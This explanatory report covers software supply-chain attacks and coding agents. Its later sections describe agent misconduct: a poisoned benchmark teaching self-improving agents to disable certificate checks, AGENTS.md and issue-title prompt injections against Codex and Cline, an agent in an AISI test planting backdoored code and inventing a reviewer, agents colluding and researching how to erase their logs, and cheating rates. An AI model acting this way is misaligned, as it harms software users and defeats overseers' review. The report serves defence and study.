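There is little evidence on how well agents write Dockerfiles. Soualhi and Suleiman counted edits to container files but didn't assess the content of those edits, and Ghammam and Almukhtar searched agent-written build files for flaws but didn't include Dockerfiles.

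It is therefore unknown whether agents pin base images less often than people do. Ghammam and Almukhtar found wildcards in build scripts, which suggests that agents sometimes leave versions open, but this may not apply to Dockerfiles, where people also often use tags instead of digests. A fair comparison would match agent and human Dockerfiles from the same projects and count how many of each specify a digest.

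### How stolen credentials spread a compromise

The tj-actions attack exposed secrets in at most thousands of repositories. It could have spread further if the malicious code had used each stolen secret to infect something else. In September 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next) did this on npm.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 500 packages. The worm searched developers' machines for credentials, including GitHub tokens and cloud account keys. It then logged in to npm as each developer, added itself to their other packages and published them. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that the affected packages included some from the security firm CrowdStrike.

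A worm that spreads by publishing infected packages can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, a build machine installs one infected package and holds a token that can publish 20 others, so the worm infects those 20. If two of the machines that install them each hold tokens for 20 more packages, the next round adds 40, and the one after that may add 80. The worm spreads without an attacker choosing targets, and its growth depends almost entirely on how many machines both install packages and hold publishing credentials, as CI servers often do.

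In November 2025, the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) passed on reports of an evolved, destructive version of the worm that stole credentials while a package was still installing (*NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity*, 2025). GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) also identified compromised credentials and install scripts as the way these campaigns spread.

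#### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run in CI. Fiedler and Larson cite an investigation that traced the compromise to a `pull_request_target` workflow that attackers had exploited about three weeks earlier. Through Trivy, the attackers obtained an API token and published malicious versions of two Python packages in March. One was LiteLLM, which programs use to call AI models, and the other came from the communications company Telnyx.

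Trent (2026) gives more details in a newsletter, *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, which is not an official account. The Trivy team had replaced some of its credentials after the first break-in but missed others, which the attackers then used. On 19 March, the attackers moved most of the version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious commits. Projects that called the component by tag ran the attackers' code the next time they scanned for vulnerabilities.

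Both attacks in this chain used weaknesses that projects already knew about. A `pull_request_target` workflow had led to the Ultralytics attack 15 months earlier, and the tj-actions attackers had moved tags almost exactly a year earlier. The victims were sensible to run a security scanner in CI, which normally makes a project safer. But a scanner is still outside code, and it can expose a publishing token if it runs in the same job.

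PyPI's staff helped the LiteLLM and Telnyx maintainers remove the bad releases and replace their tokens. Both projects have since moved to trusted publishing, so their workflows no longer need a stored token.

In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), GitHub writes that no single measure can stop these attacks, and describes changes aimed at each stage of an attack. Important npm accounts now become read-only for 72 hours after an email address change or the use of a recovery code, which gives the owner time to react to a takeover. GitHub is also testing a log of the outside addresses that a workflow contacts. For now the log only records traffic, so it could reveal a theft but not prevent one.

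Teams can reduce the risk without waiting for the platforms by installing packages, running tests and letting agents work on machines that hold no publishing credentials. They can keep those credentials for a short final job that runs as little outside code as possible. An infected package could still damage the test machine or the code produced there, but it would have no publishing token there to help it spread.

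## Build tools and agents that pass tampering to their successors

Keeping credentials away from build machines limits what a compromise can reach, but every build still depends on tools that somebody else compiled. The most important is usually the compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run. In the SolarWinds attack, the tampering with Orion stopped when the attackers removed their tool from the build server. A trusting-trust attack can continue long after the attacker has lost access, because the tampered compiler adds the tampering to every later version of the compiler.

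### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described the attack in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), builds up the attack in three stages.

Thompson starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This matters for the attack because such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

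In the second stage, Thompson shows that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. The C compiler was written in C, so each version compiled the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the source and compiles it. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source then defines `\v` only as `\v`, but the compiled compiler still contains the number 11 and passes it on to each new version.

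The third stage uses the same trick for a backdoor. Thompson added a rule that detected when the compiler was compiling Unix's login program and made that program accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this rule, so he added another, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both rules into the result. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both rules from the source.

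A reviewer who then reads the source of the compiler and the login program will find nothing wrong, because the source is clean. Rebuilding both programs from that source doesn't help either, because the rebuild uses the compiler already on the machine, which puts the rules back.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code would protect people from untrusted code. He was right about source code, but other methods can find the tampering in the compiled program. Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) drew attention to one of them, David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds the compiler using a second compiler and compares the results.

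Thompson used the C compiler only as an example. He said any "program-handling program" would have worked, such as an assembler, a loader (which puts programs into memory to run) or even processor microcode, and that tampering would be harder to detect at lower levels. Many ordinary build tools also handle programs. In 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack through `strip`, a small utility that removes unneeded data from finished programs.

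### The Multics report and the trial at Bell Labs

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help him find it. Karger and Schell (2002) explain in *Thirty Years Later* that the document was their 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an operating system that influenced Unix. They gave Thompson a new copy after the lecture appeared, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

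A backdoor hidden in a compiled program disappears when someone recompiles the program from clean source. The US Air Force's contract for Multics required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source so that the Pentagon could do this. In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell pointed out that a backdoor in the compiler would survive even if the Pentagon recompiled the entire system, including the compiler. They thought this kind of backdoor would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service. One of those attacks had taken about 18 hours of work.

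Karger and Schell tested the supply chain, though they didn't build the compiler attack. They put a disabled backdoor into the Multics development system at MIT and confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after they published their report, even though the report hinted that it existed.

Thompson did build the compiler attack. Cox obtained the code from him and, in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), dates it to June 1975 at the latest. The attack consists of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the tampered compiler, and the group's login program eventually got the backdoor. But a bug made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth, and at some point they broke the mechanism that copied the attack into each new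 compiler and ended up with a clean one. As Thompson remembers it, they never worked out what they had broken.

Schneier tells a more alarming version, in which the victims never noticed anything because the compiler had also altered the tool they used to inspect compiled programs. The surviving code changes only the compiler and the login program, so Cox's account is probably more reliable. Cox also rejects a rumour that the backdoor spread outside Bell Labs.

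Cox ran the code in a simulator of 1970s Unix. After installing the tampered compiler, he rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source and could still log in with the secret password. The tampered compiler was 12,918 bytes long, about 20% larger than the clean one at 10,724 bytes. Anyone with a clean copy for comparison would have seen the difference immediately. But a team whose only compiler is the tampered one has no such copy and can't make one by recompiling.

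### Infected development tools in the real world

Induc, a virus that security companies found in August 2009, is the clearest case of a self-reproducing infection in a development tool. It infected Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. According to F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009), it altered a standard library in versions 4 to 7, so every program a developer compiled with an infected copy contained the virus. When somebody ran one of those programs on another computer with Delphi, the virus infected that computer's copy too.

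Software companies spread Induc without knowing it. Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* reports that the security firm Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs within about a day. One of them connected design software to woodworking machinery. eWeek's *security researchers find virus targeting delphi programs* quotes a researcher who named a chat program and other popular downloads among the infected programs.

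iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language* reported that the Induc samples Sophos had seen did nothing but spread, and Cluley suggested that the virus might have been a demonstration that got out of hand. Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) attributes its several months of unnoticed spread to its harmlessness. A version that stole passwords might have attracted attention sooner, but it could have done a lot of harm first.

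The most important similarity between Induc and Thompson's attack is that a developer could read every line of their own program and still ship malicious code. However, Induc spread between computers like an ordinary virus, rather than relying on a compiler to compile its own successor. The altered library was also a separate file that a developer could replace with a clean copy.

XcodeGhost, which is sometimes mentioned alongside these cases, was a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, from 2015. Developers who used it unknowingly added malicious code to their apps, and investigators found about 4,000 affected apps worldwide. XcodeGhost didn't reproduce, because those apps didn't infect other copies of Xcode. It could spread to other developers only if they installed the tampered copy. The package worms that spread through npm did reproduce, but they used stolen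 publishing credentials and didn't alter build tools.

None of these was a complete trusting-trust attack. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would be very hard to find. Attackers may also have little reason to attempt one when a stolen token or a moved tag is enough.

### Coding agents that write their next version

A coding agent also handles programs, and some agents now help to write their own successors. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that Claude Code writes much of the code for its new versions, and that people then review that code. Some research systems go further and improve themselves automatically. Such a system attempts a benchmark (a set of automatically scored test tasks), studies its failures, changes its own instructions, tools and other surrounding code, and tries again. The underlying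 AI model stays the same.

Roesner and Kohno asked whether a bad benchmark could make later versions of an agent write insecure code for other people. They assumed an attacker who could supply the benchmark but couldn't change the agent or the model. An attacker could do this by tampering with a public benchmark that a team then downloaded.

They tested three published systems:

- The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself and mostly builds on the versions that score best.
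- The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites the instructions for its coding agent, after three AI reviewers have considered each change.
- Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that rewrites the instructions of another.

In the main experiment, the poisoned benchmark favoured code that switched off certificate checks. A program normally checks a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Without this check, someone who controls the network can read the traffic or replace a download. The fault is easy to miss in testing because the program otherwise works normally.

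After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave each one ten neutral tasks and ran each task three times. The tasks used ordinary public web addresses with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to turn off certificate checks.

| System | Model | Insecure solutions in each poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
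| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |

Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions, but the researchers didn't run this comparison for every combination. In the two runs with Hyperagents and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, the agent had added an instruction to disable certificate checks by the third round in one and by the second in the other.

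The perfect scores make the attack look more reliable than it was. Each row describes only one or two evolved agents, and the 30 solutions from a single agent are not independent tests. The attack succeeded in seven of eleven runs. The researchers had also picked this flaw because it did well in early experiments with five kinds of flaw.

The effect extended beyond simple web requests. In another test, the agents wrote code that needed a web connection only incidentally, such as code to install a package. They switched off certificate checks in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, depending on the agent, even when the task didn't mention security and HTTPS appeared only in the web address. An agent that does this could write an installer that accepts a substituted package.

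#### Where the attack failed

The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack. Its prompt encourages general improvements to the agent's coding ability and discourages fixes for particular tasks. In early tests it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed, so Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage such tools, which a real attacker in their scenario couldn't have done. The protection seems to have been accidental, since the system's designers wanted to stop it from specialising too much in its benchmark.

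Even with the changed prompt, two of the three models didn't pass the flaw on. In one run gpt-oss-120b created an unsafe tool but never used it on the neutral tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created tools that were safe by default, but it wrote insecure code in SICA and Hyperagents, so a more capable model is not enough protection if the system around it rewards the wrong thing.

Roesner and Kohno also tried to make agents add a backdoor that would release private records. This worked in only one of nine runs, and in that run 12 of 30 solutions contained it. SICA and Hyperagents worked out why they were failing the benchmark but didn't turn the backdoor into a general instruction.

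Two other common flaws passed to successors more easily. The first, skipping the signature check on tokens that prove who a user is, appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the changed Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA. The second was an unsafe way of reading YAML, the format of most CI workflow files. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the most dangerous method in all 30 solutions, while Hyperagents used a less dangerous but still risky one in 23 and SICA in 9. The researchers ran each system only once on these flaws.

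Thompson could make his compiler insert any backdoor he liked. These agents mostly picked up insecure shortcuts that programmers already use, and rarely learned a made-up backdoor. This limits the attacker, although shortcuts such as disabling certificate checks would still be useful to many attackers.

#### What the AI reviewers did

SICA's three AI reviewers approved the bad instructions. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, they supported disabling the checks everywhere and raised concerns only about complexity and testing. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent rewriting the instructions called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a narrower rule. The reviewers asked it to simplify the guidance, and the original instruction stayed.

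The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, told to reject anything insecure. It approved the first change, reasoning that the setting was meant only for tests, and half of the resulting agent's solutions to the neutral tasks were insecure. In the next round it rejected the proposal to trade security for a better score, and all the solutions were secure. This was a small experiment with one model, but it suggests that benchmark scores can influence a reviewer as well as the agent. Roesner and Kohno suggest letting the security check veto changes regardless of their score.

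### Whether clean tasks remove the contamination

To find out how long the contamination lasted, Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent from each system and let it continue improving itself on different tasks. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions to the neutral tasks were insecure afterwards.

| Tasks used for further self-improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
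|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of the same benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks had almost no effect because they didn't penalise the flaw. Code that skips a certificate check still works when the certificate is valid, so the agent had no reason to remove the instruction.

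The failure of the general security benchmark is more worrying because the researchers had added a certificate task to it. The task's wording didn't reliably trigger the bad behaviour, so an affected agent passed it about half the time. Passing it didn't change what the agent did on other tasks.

Only the tasks written with knowledge of the original attack made a large difference, and even those didn't always remove the cause. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a narrower version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but left the unsafe one in place. A team that doesn't know what the original attack was may therefore do better to restore an earlier version of the agent than to try to remove the problem through training.

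### How close the comparison is

The contamination lasted because the agents started each round with the files of an earlier version, and nothing made them delete the bad line. Thompson's compiler, by contrast, actively reinserted the tampering into a clean copy. Roesner and Kohno didn't test whether an affected agent would write the line back after a person had removed it. If a team restored the original instructions and tools, the contamination should disappear, because the attack never changed the model and the original agents didn't write these flaws on the neutral tasks. The contamination spread more like a bad line in a template that every new project copies, so it isn't a trusting-trust attack by the strict definition.

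Thompson's mechanism was also deterministic, as the tampered compiler inserted the backdoor every time it recognised the login program. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the surrounding system and the wording of the task, none of which the attacker controlled in these experiments. This makes the attack less reliable but also makes it harder to show that an agent is clean, because a few safe answers are weak evidence, as the general security benchmark showed.

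The defender's biggest advantage is that the contamination was readable. The instructions were in English and the tools were in ordinary code, so nobody needed a second compiler to find it. Roesner and Kohno expect standard security scanners to catch the certificate flaw easily, either in the benchmark or in the evolved agent. They warn that attackers could choose subtler flaws, but those may be harder to make an agent learn.

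This advantage would be much smaller if the fault were in the model itself. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line, so a model resembles Thompson's compiled program more closely than an instruction file does. The experiments did not change the models, so they provide no evidence about that case.

There is also no evidence that such an attack has harmed anyone. Roesner and Kohno don't know of any production software written by the three systems, and the models they used are no longer the newest. People review new versions of Claude Code, whereas these systems changed themselves without human approval.

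### Instruction files that later agents obey

The harmful instructions in SICA and Hyperagents were plain text that the coding agent read before it started work. Everyday coding agents, including agents from different companies, read project files such as AGENTS.md in the same way. A harmful instruction that one agent adds there can therefore spread more widely than in the experiments, where only the agent's own successors inherited it.

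The nonexistent package `react-codeshift`, mentioned earlier, shows how this can happen without an attacker. One model apparently introduced the name by mistake, and it became an instruction for many later agents. The agents didn't spread it unaided, since people copied the instructions that named it.

An agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next, is another possible route. Roesner and Kohno cite several studies of attacks on memory and point out that a prompt injection, which normally works only while the agent is reading the malicious text, could persist through memory files. Memory stored outside the repository may be harder to check than AGENTS.md because changes to it won't appear in a pull request.

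Nobody seems to have measured how often agents write harmful lines into shared instruction files. Removing any such line should be far easier than cleaning Thompson's compiler, since deleting it is enough unless an agent puts it back. Noticing the line may be harder than removing it. One of the instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for SICA told the coding agent to "provide a way to disable SSL verification when needed" (SSL is the older name for the protocol behind HTTPS). A reviewer could easily accept this as sensible advice, because some internal test servers do need it. The agent then switched the checks off in all 30 neutral solutions, though none of the servers needed this. A team therefore has to compare the agent's work with and without the instruction file, as well as read the file, to find out how the agent applies the advice.

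## Agents that are manipulated, and agents that plant code themselves

An outsider can also get a harmful line into an instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulation in which the company's security testers did this through a dependency. A developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting in a Hello World program, but a malicious library used by the program had altered the AGENTS.md file that Codex reads. Codex added a five-minute pause that the developer hadn't asked for and didn't mention it in its pull request summary. The attack worked even though the testers had switched off the agent's internet access.

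NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI replied in August that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA considers this assessment fair, because a malicious library can already run code on the machine.

OpenAI is right about the machine, but its answer leaves out how long the damage lasts. When a team removes a malicious library, a line that the agent added stays in the team's own source. The line also arrives in a pull request from a tool the team trusts. A reviewer who relies on the summary instead of reading the changed lines would miss the pause. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions, limiting which files agents can write to and setting up alerts for unexpected changes to instruction files.

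### The Cline release

An attack on Cline, a popular coding agent, had real consequences. In December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which another agent, running on Claude, sorted new issues (bug reports and requests). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could use an issue's title to make the agent run code of the attacker's choosing. The workflow had few permissions, but it shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials.

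The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February, then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

The only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. npm still ran such scripts automatically then. The release was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline replaced the release, revoked the token and said that no malicious code had been delivered.

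That statement is accurate but not very reassuring, because an agent with full access to users' systems was installed without their consent, and whoever held the token could have published something much worse. Two human failures made the damage possible, as Cline did not close the hole in January or revoke the right token in February.

### Models tampered with before use

A backdoor in the model would be harder to find than a malicious issue title or instruction file. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that researchers at ServiceNow, which sells AI agents to businesses, found it easy to plant backdoors through the process developers use to improve their agents.

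The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the result shows that the attack is feasible, not that it is common. A test would reveal such a backdoor only if it happened to include the trigger. A team can choose its supplier carefully and limit what the agent can reach, but neither measure would show that the model has no backdoor.

### How often agents cheat on their tasks

An agent can also write a harmful line when nobody has manipulated it or its model. The best-measured form is cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами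 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

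Models differ so much that switching models may reduce cheating more than any instruction would. Google's three models also differ this much from one another.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario close to build work, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a large artifact that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A pull request review would not have caught this, because the agent didn't need to change any files in the repository. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how closely the other scenarios resemble build work.

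The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others, and AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large effect on cheating. AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

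AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. A reviewer who asks an agent whether its change to a workflow was proper should therefore not rely much on the answer.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. A line in AGENTS.md that forbids weakening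 the tests is probably worth writing, but a team shouldn't rely on it.

Estimates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for it. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of similar security tasks. NIST used older data from a different mix of models and warned that its detection tool could have missed cases.

#### Loosened checks

None of these figures measures how often an agent weakens a check to make a build pass. OWASP reports that agents delete or weaken failing tests but gives no rate. Security puzzles are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary builds.

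The closest published method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which adapts a well-known set of command-line and coding tasks. Each task contains a planted shortcut, and software can detect whether the agent took it, so no person or other model has to judge the result. The same approach would suit build configuration. Researchers could give agents a build with a real fault and count how often the agents switch off the failing step instead of repairing the program.

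### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project and invented a reviewer to vouch for the code.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's tests of seven models on two simulated computer networks. In each of 122 runs, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

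The figures imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of its 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against reading the 17 and the two as rates, because AISI didn't establish that it had tested the models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind.

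The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional setting, and coincidental matches led it to two developers unconnected to the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically download an update of their software. It then opened a pull request that combined a genuine bug fix with hidden malicious code.

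The target was myNetwork, a network-scanning program. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code while looking for projects to contribute to and posted a warning. The agent denied that the code was malicious. It also created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to back up the claim that the update was clean. Demir began to doubt himself, but checked the code again with Claude's help and stood by the warning. The maintainer rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

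#### What a merge would have reached

Anyone who worked on myNetwork after a merge would have been exposed, because developers run a project's code on their own machines. The Hacker News adds that the release workflow would have spread the attack to anyone who later downloaded the program's installers. Working as intended, the workflow would have built the malicious code into the official installers.

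The agent seems to have understood this, because it pressed the maintainer to release the change as well as merge it. Users would have had no reason to look at the pull request or the argument below it. The release workflow would have distributed whatever the maintainer accepted, so the agent didn't need to edit the workflow or steal a publishing credential.

#### Why it failed

AISI credits human review and ordinary good practice, but warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. It says the margin depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In this case, the warning came from a student who was there by chance. Without it, the maintainer might still have found the code, but would have been reviewing a useful bug fix that at least one apparent user had recommended.

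The agent was also in a relatively weak position because it posed as a human outsider, and Soualhi and Suleiman found that most pull requests from human outsiders get a review. An agent working under a team member's account would not need to invent an identity, and it might be able to merge the change itself.

The false endorsements resemble the pressure campaign against XZ Utils, but the agent's attempt lasted only a day and a half, which probably made it easier to spot. Still, an agent can try the same thing on many projects at once, with little effort on each.

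#### AISI's caveats

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents didn't break out of their test environment. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from real websites, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, finds the outcome entirely unsurprising given this set-up.

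Some tasks were also misconfigured. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt wrongly listed the intended way into the network as off limits, so the agent had reason to think that no permitted solution existed. Misconfiguration can't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because some occurred in runs with correct instructions.

It is unclear what the agent believed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that its reasoning sometimes suggested it knew it was acting in the real world and sometimes that it thought it was still in the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as concluding that GitHub was "genuinely real", although it apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise. If so, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be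 real, but they would have been just as dangerous to myNetwork's users.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. Gooding reports that code from another run executed in at least 53 of GitHub's Dependabot containers, with no sign that it got any further. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere. It has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

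AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling the review's scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published later that month, covers a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Cheating and planned sabotage

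Mythos 5 deceived people, but apparently only to finish its assigned task. In planned sabotage, an agent would alter a build to serve its own aim and hide this from the people it worked for. Schneier argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that AISI's agents found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. This argument fits the evidence on motive fairly well, but it is less convincing about the invented reviewer, because most people would recognise that as wrong without a rule against it.

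The Hugging Face incident also began with an attempt to get a better result on a test. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that around 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents that are trying to cheat can therefore end up seriously attacking outsiders, even if they have no hidden long-term aim.

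It is less clear whether frequent cheating makes sabotage more likely. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This is a reason to prefer models with low cheating rates, but a low rate can't rule out sabotage, because an agent with a hidden aim could do every ordinary task honestly.

The distinction between cutting corners and sabotage matters for defence. An agent that weakens a test to finish sooner usually leaves the edit where a reviewer can find it, and a separate copy of the test would expose the fault. A saboteur would choose a change that passes both the review and the separate test. No agent in the cases described here is known to have planted code for an aim of its own, so there is no basis for quantifying that risk. Manipulation has already caused harm in ordinary use, in the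 Cline case, and requires only a hostile outsider and an agent with too much access.

Some attacks also don't have to get past human review. Gooding reports that in a separate Anthropic evaluation, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. No maintainer had to approve anything, so an agent with internet access and an account could do this without deceiving anyone.

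Logs of agents' actions offer another chance to catch them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, five of which included steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident extensively researched how to edit or delete the records of their own work, so teams should store those records where the agent can't write.

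## Reproducible builds and provenance records

Logs of an agent's actions help the team that runs the agent, but people who install the finished software almost never see them. If the build is reproducible, however, anyone can rebuild the same source and check whether the result is identical to the published artifact. If the publisher supplies a provenance attestation, users also get a signed record of which source and build system produced the artifact. Both defences tie an artifact to its source, but neither checks whether the source, or the build configuration stored with it, is safe.

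### How a rebuild check works

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, build environment and build instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical artifact. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about checking Debian's packages, Levsen (2026) adds that the software's authors or distributors decide what counts as part of the environment and the instructions.

When one of Debian's build servers makes a package, it also saves a file listing the tools and libraries it used, with their versions. Later, on another machine, a program called rebuilderd fetches the same source, recreates that environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the package on Debian's download server. The second machine should belong to someone else, because a rebuild on a server that an attacker controls could contain the same tampering.

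If the hashes of the published and rebuilt packages match, the published package came from the stated source and environment. A mismatch doesn't show what differed, so developers then use diffoscope, a tool that unpacks both packages and shows where they differ.

### Why honest builds differ

Suppose the Hello World team packages its program twice from the same commit, at 10:00 and at 10:05. If the packaging tool writes the current time into the package, the two hashes will differ even though the program is the same. Nobody could tell from the hashes whether an attacker had also changed something.

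Levsen lists the common causes of unreproducible builds as "timestamps" six times, then build paths, then "all the rest", which might include backdoors, Levsen notes. The table gives the usual causes and their fixes.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the time of the build into the artifact | Use a fixed date taken from the source, which many tools read from a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
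| File order | The operating system lists a folder's files in a different order on another machine | Sort the list before using it |
| Paths | The compiler includes the name of the folder where the build ran | Build in the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler substitute a fixed name |
| Randomness | A tool stores data in an order that changes each time it runs | Fix the random seed or sort the output |
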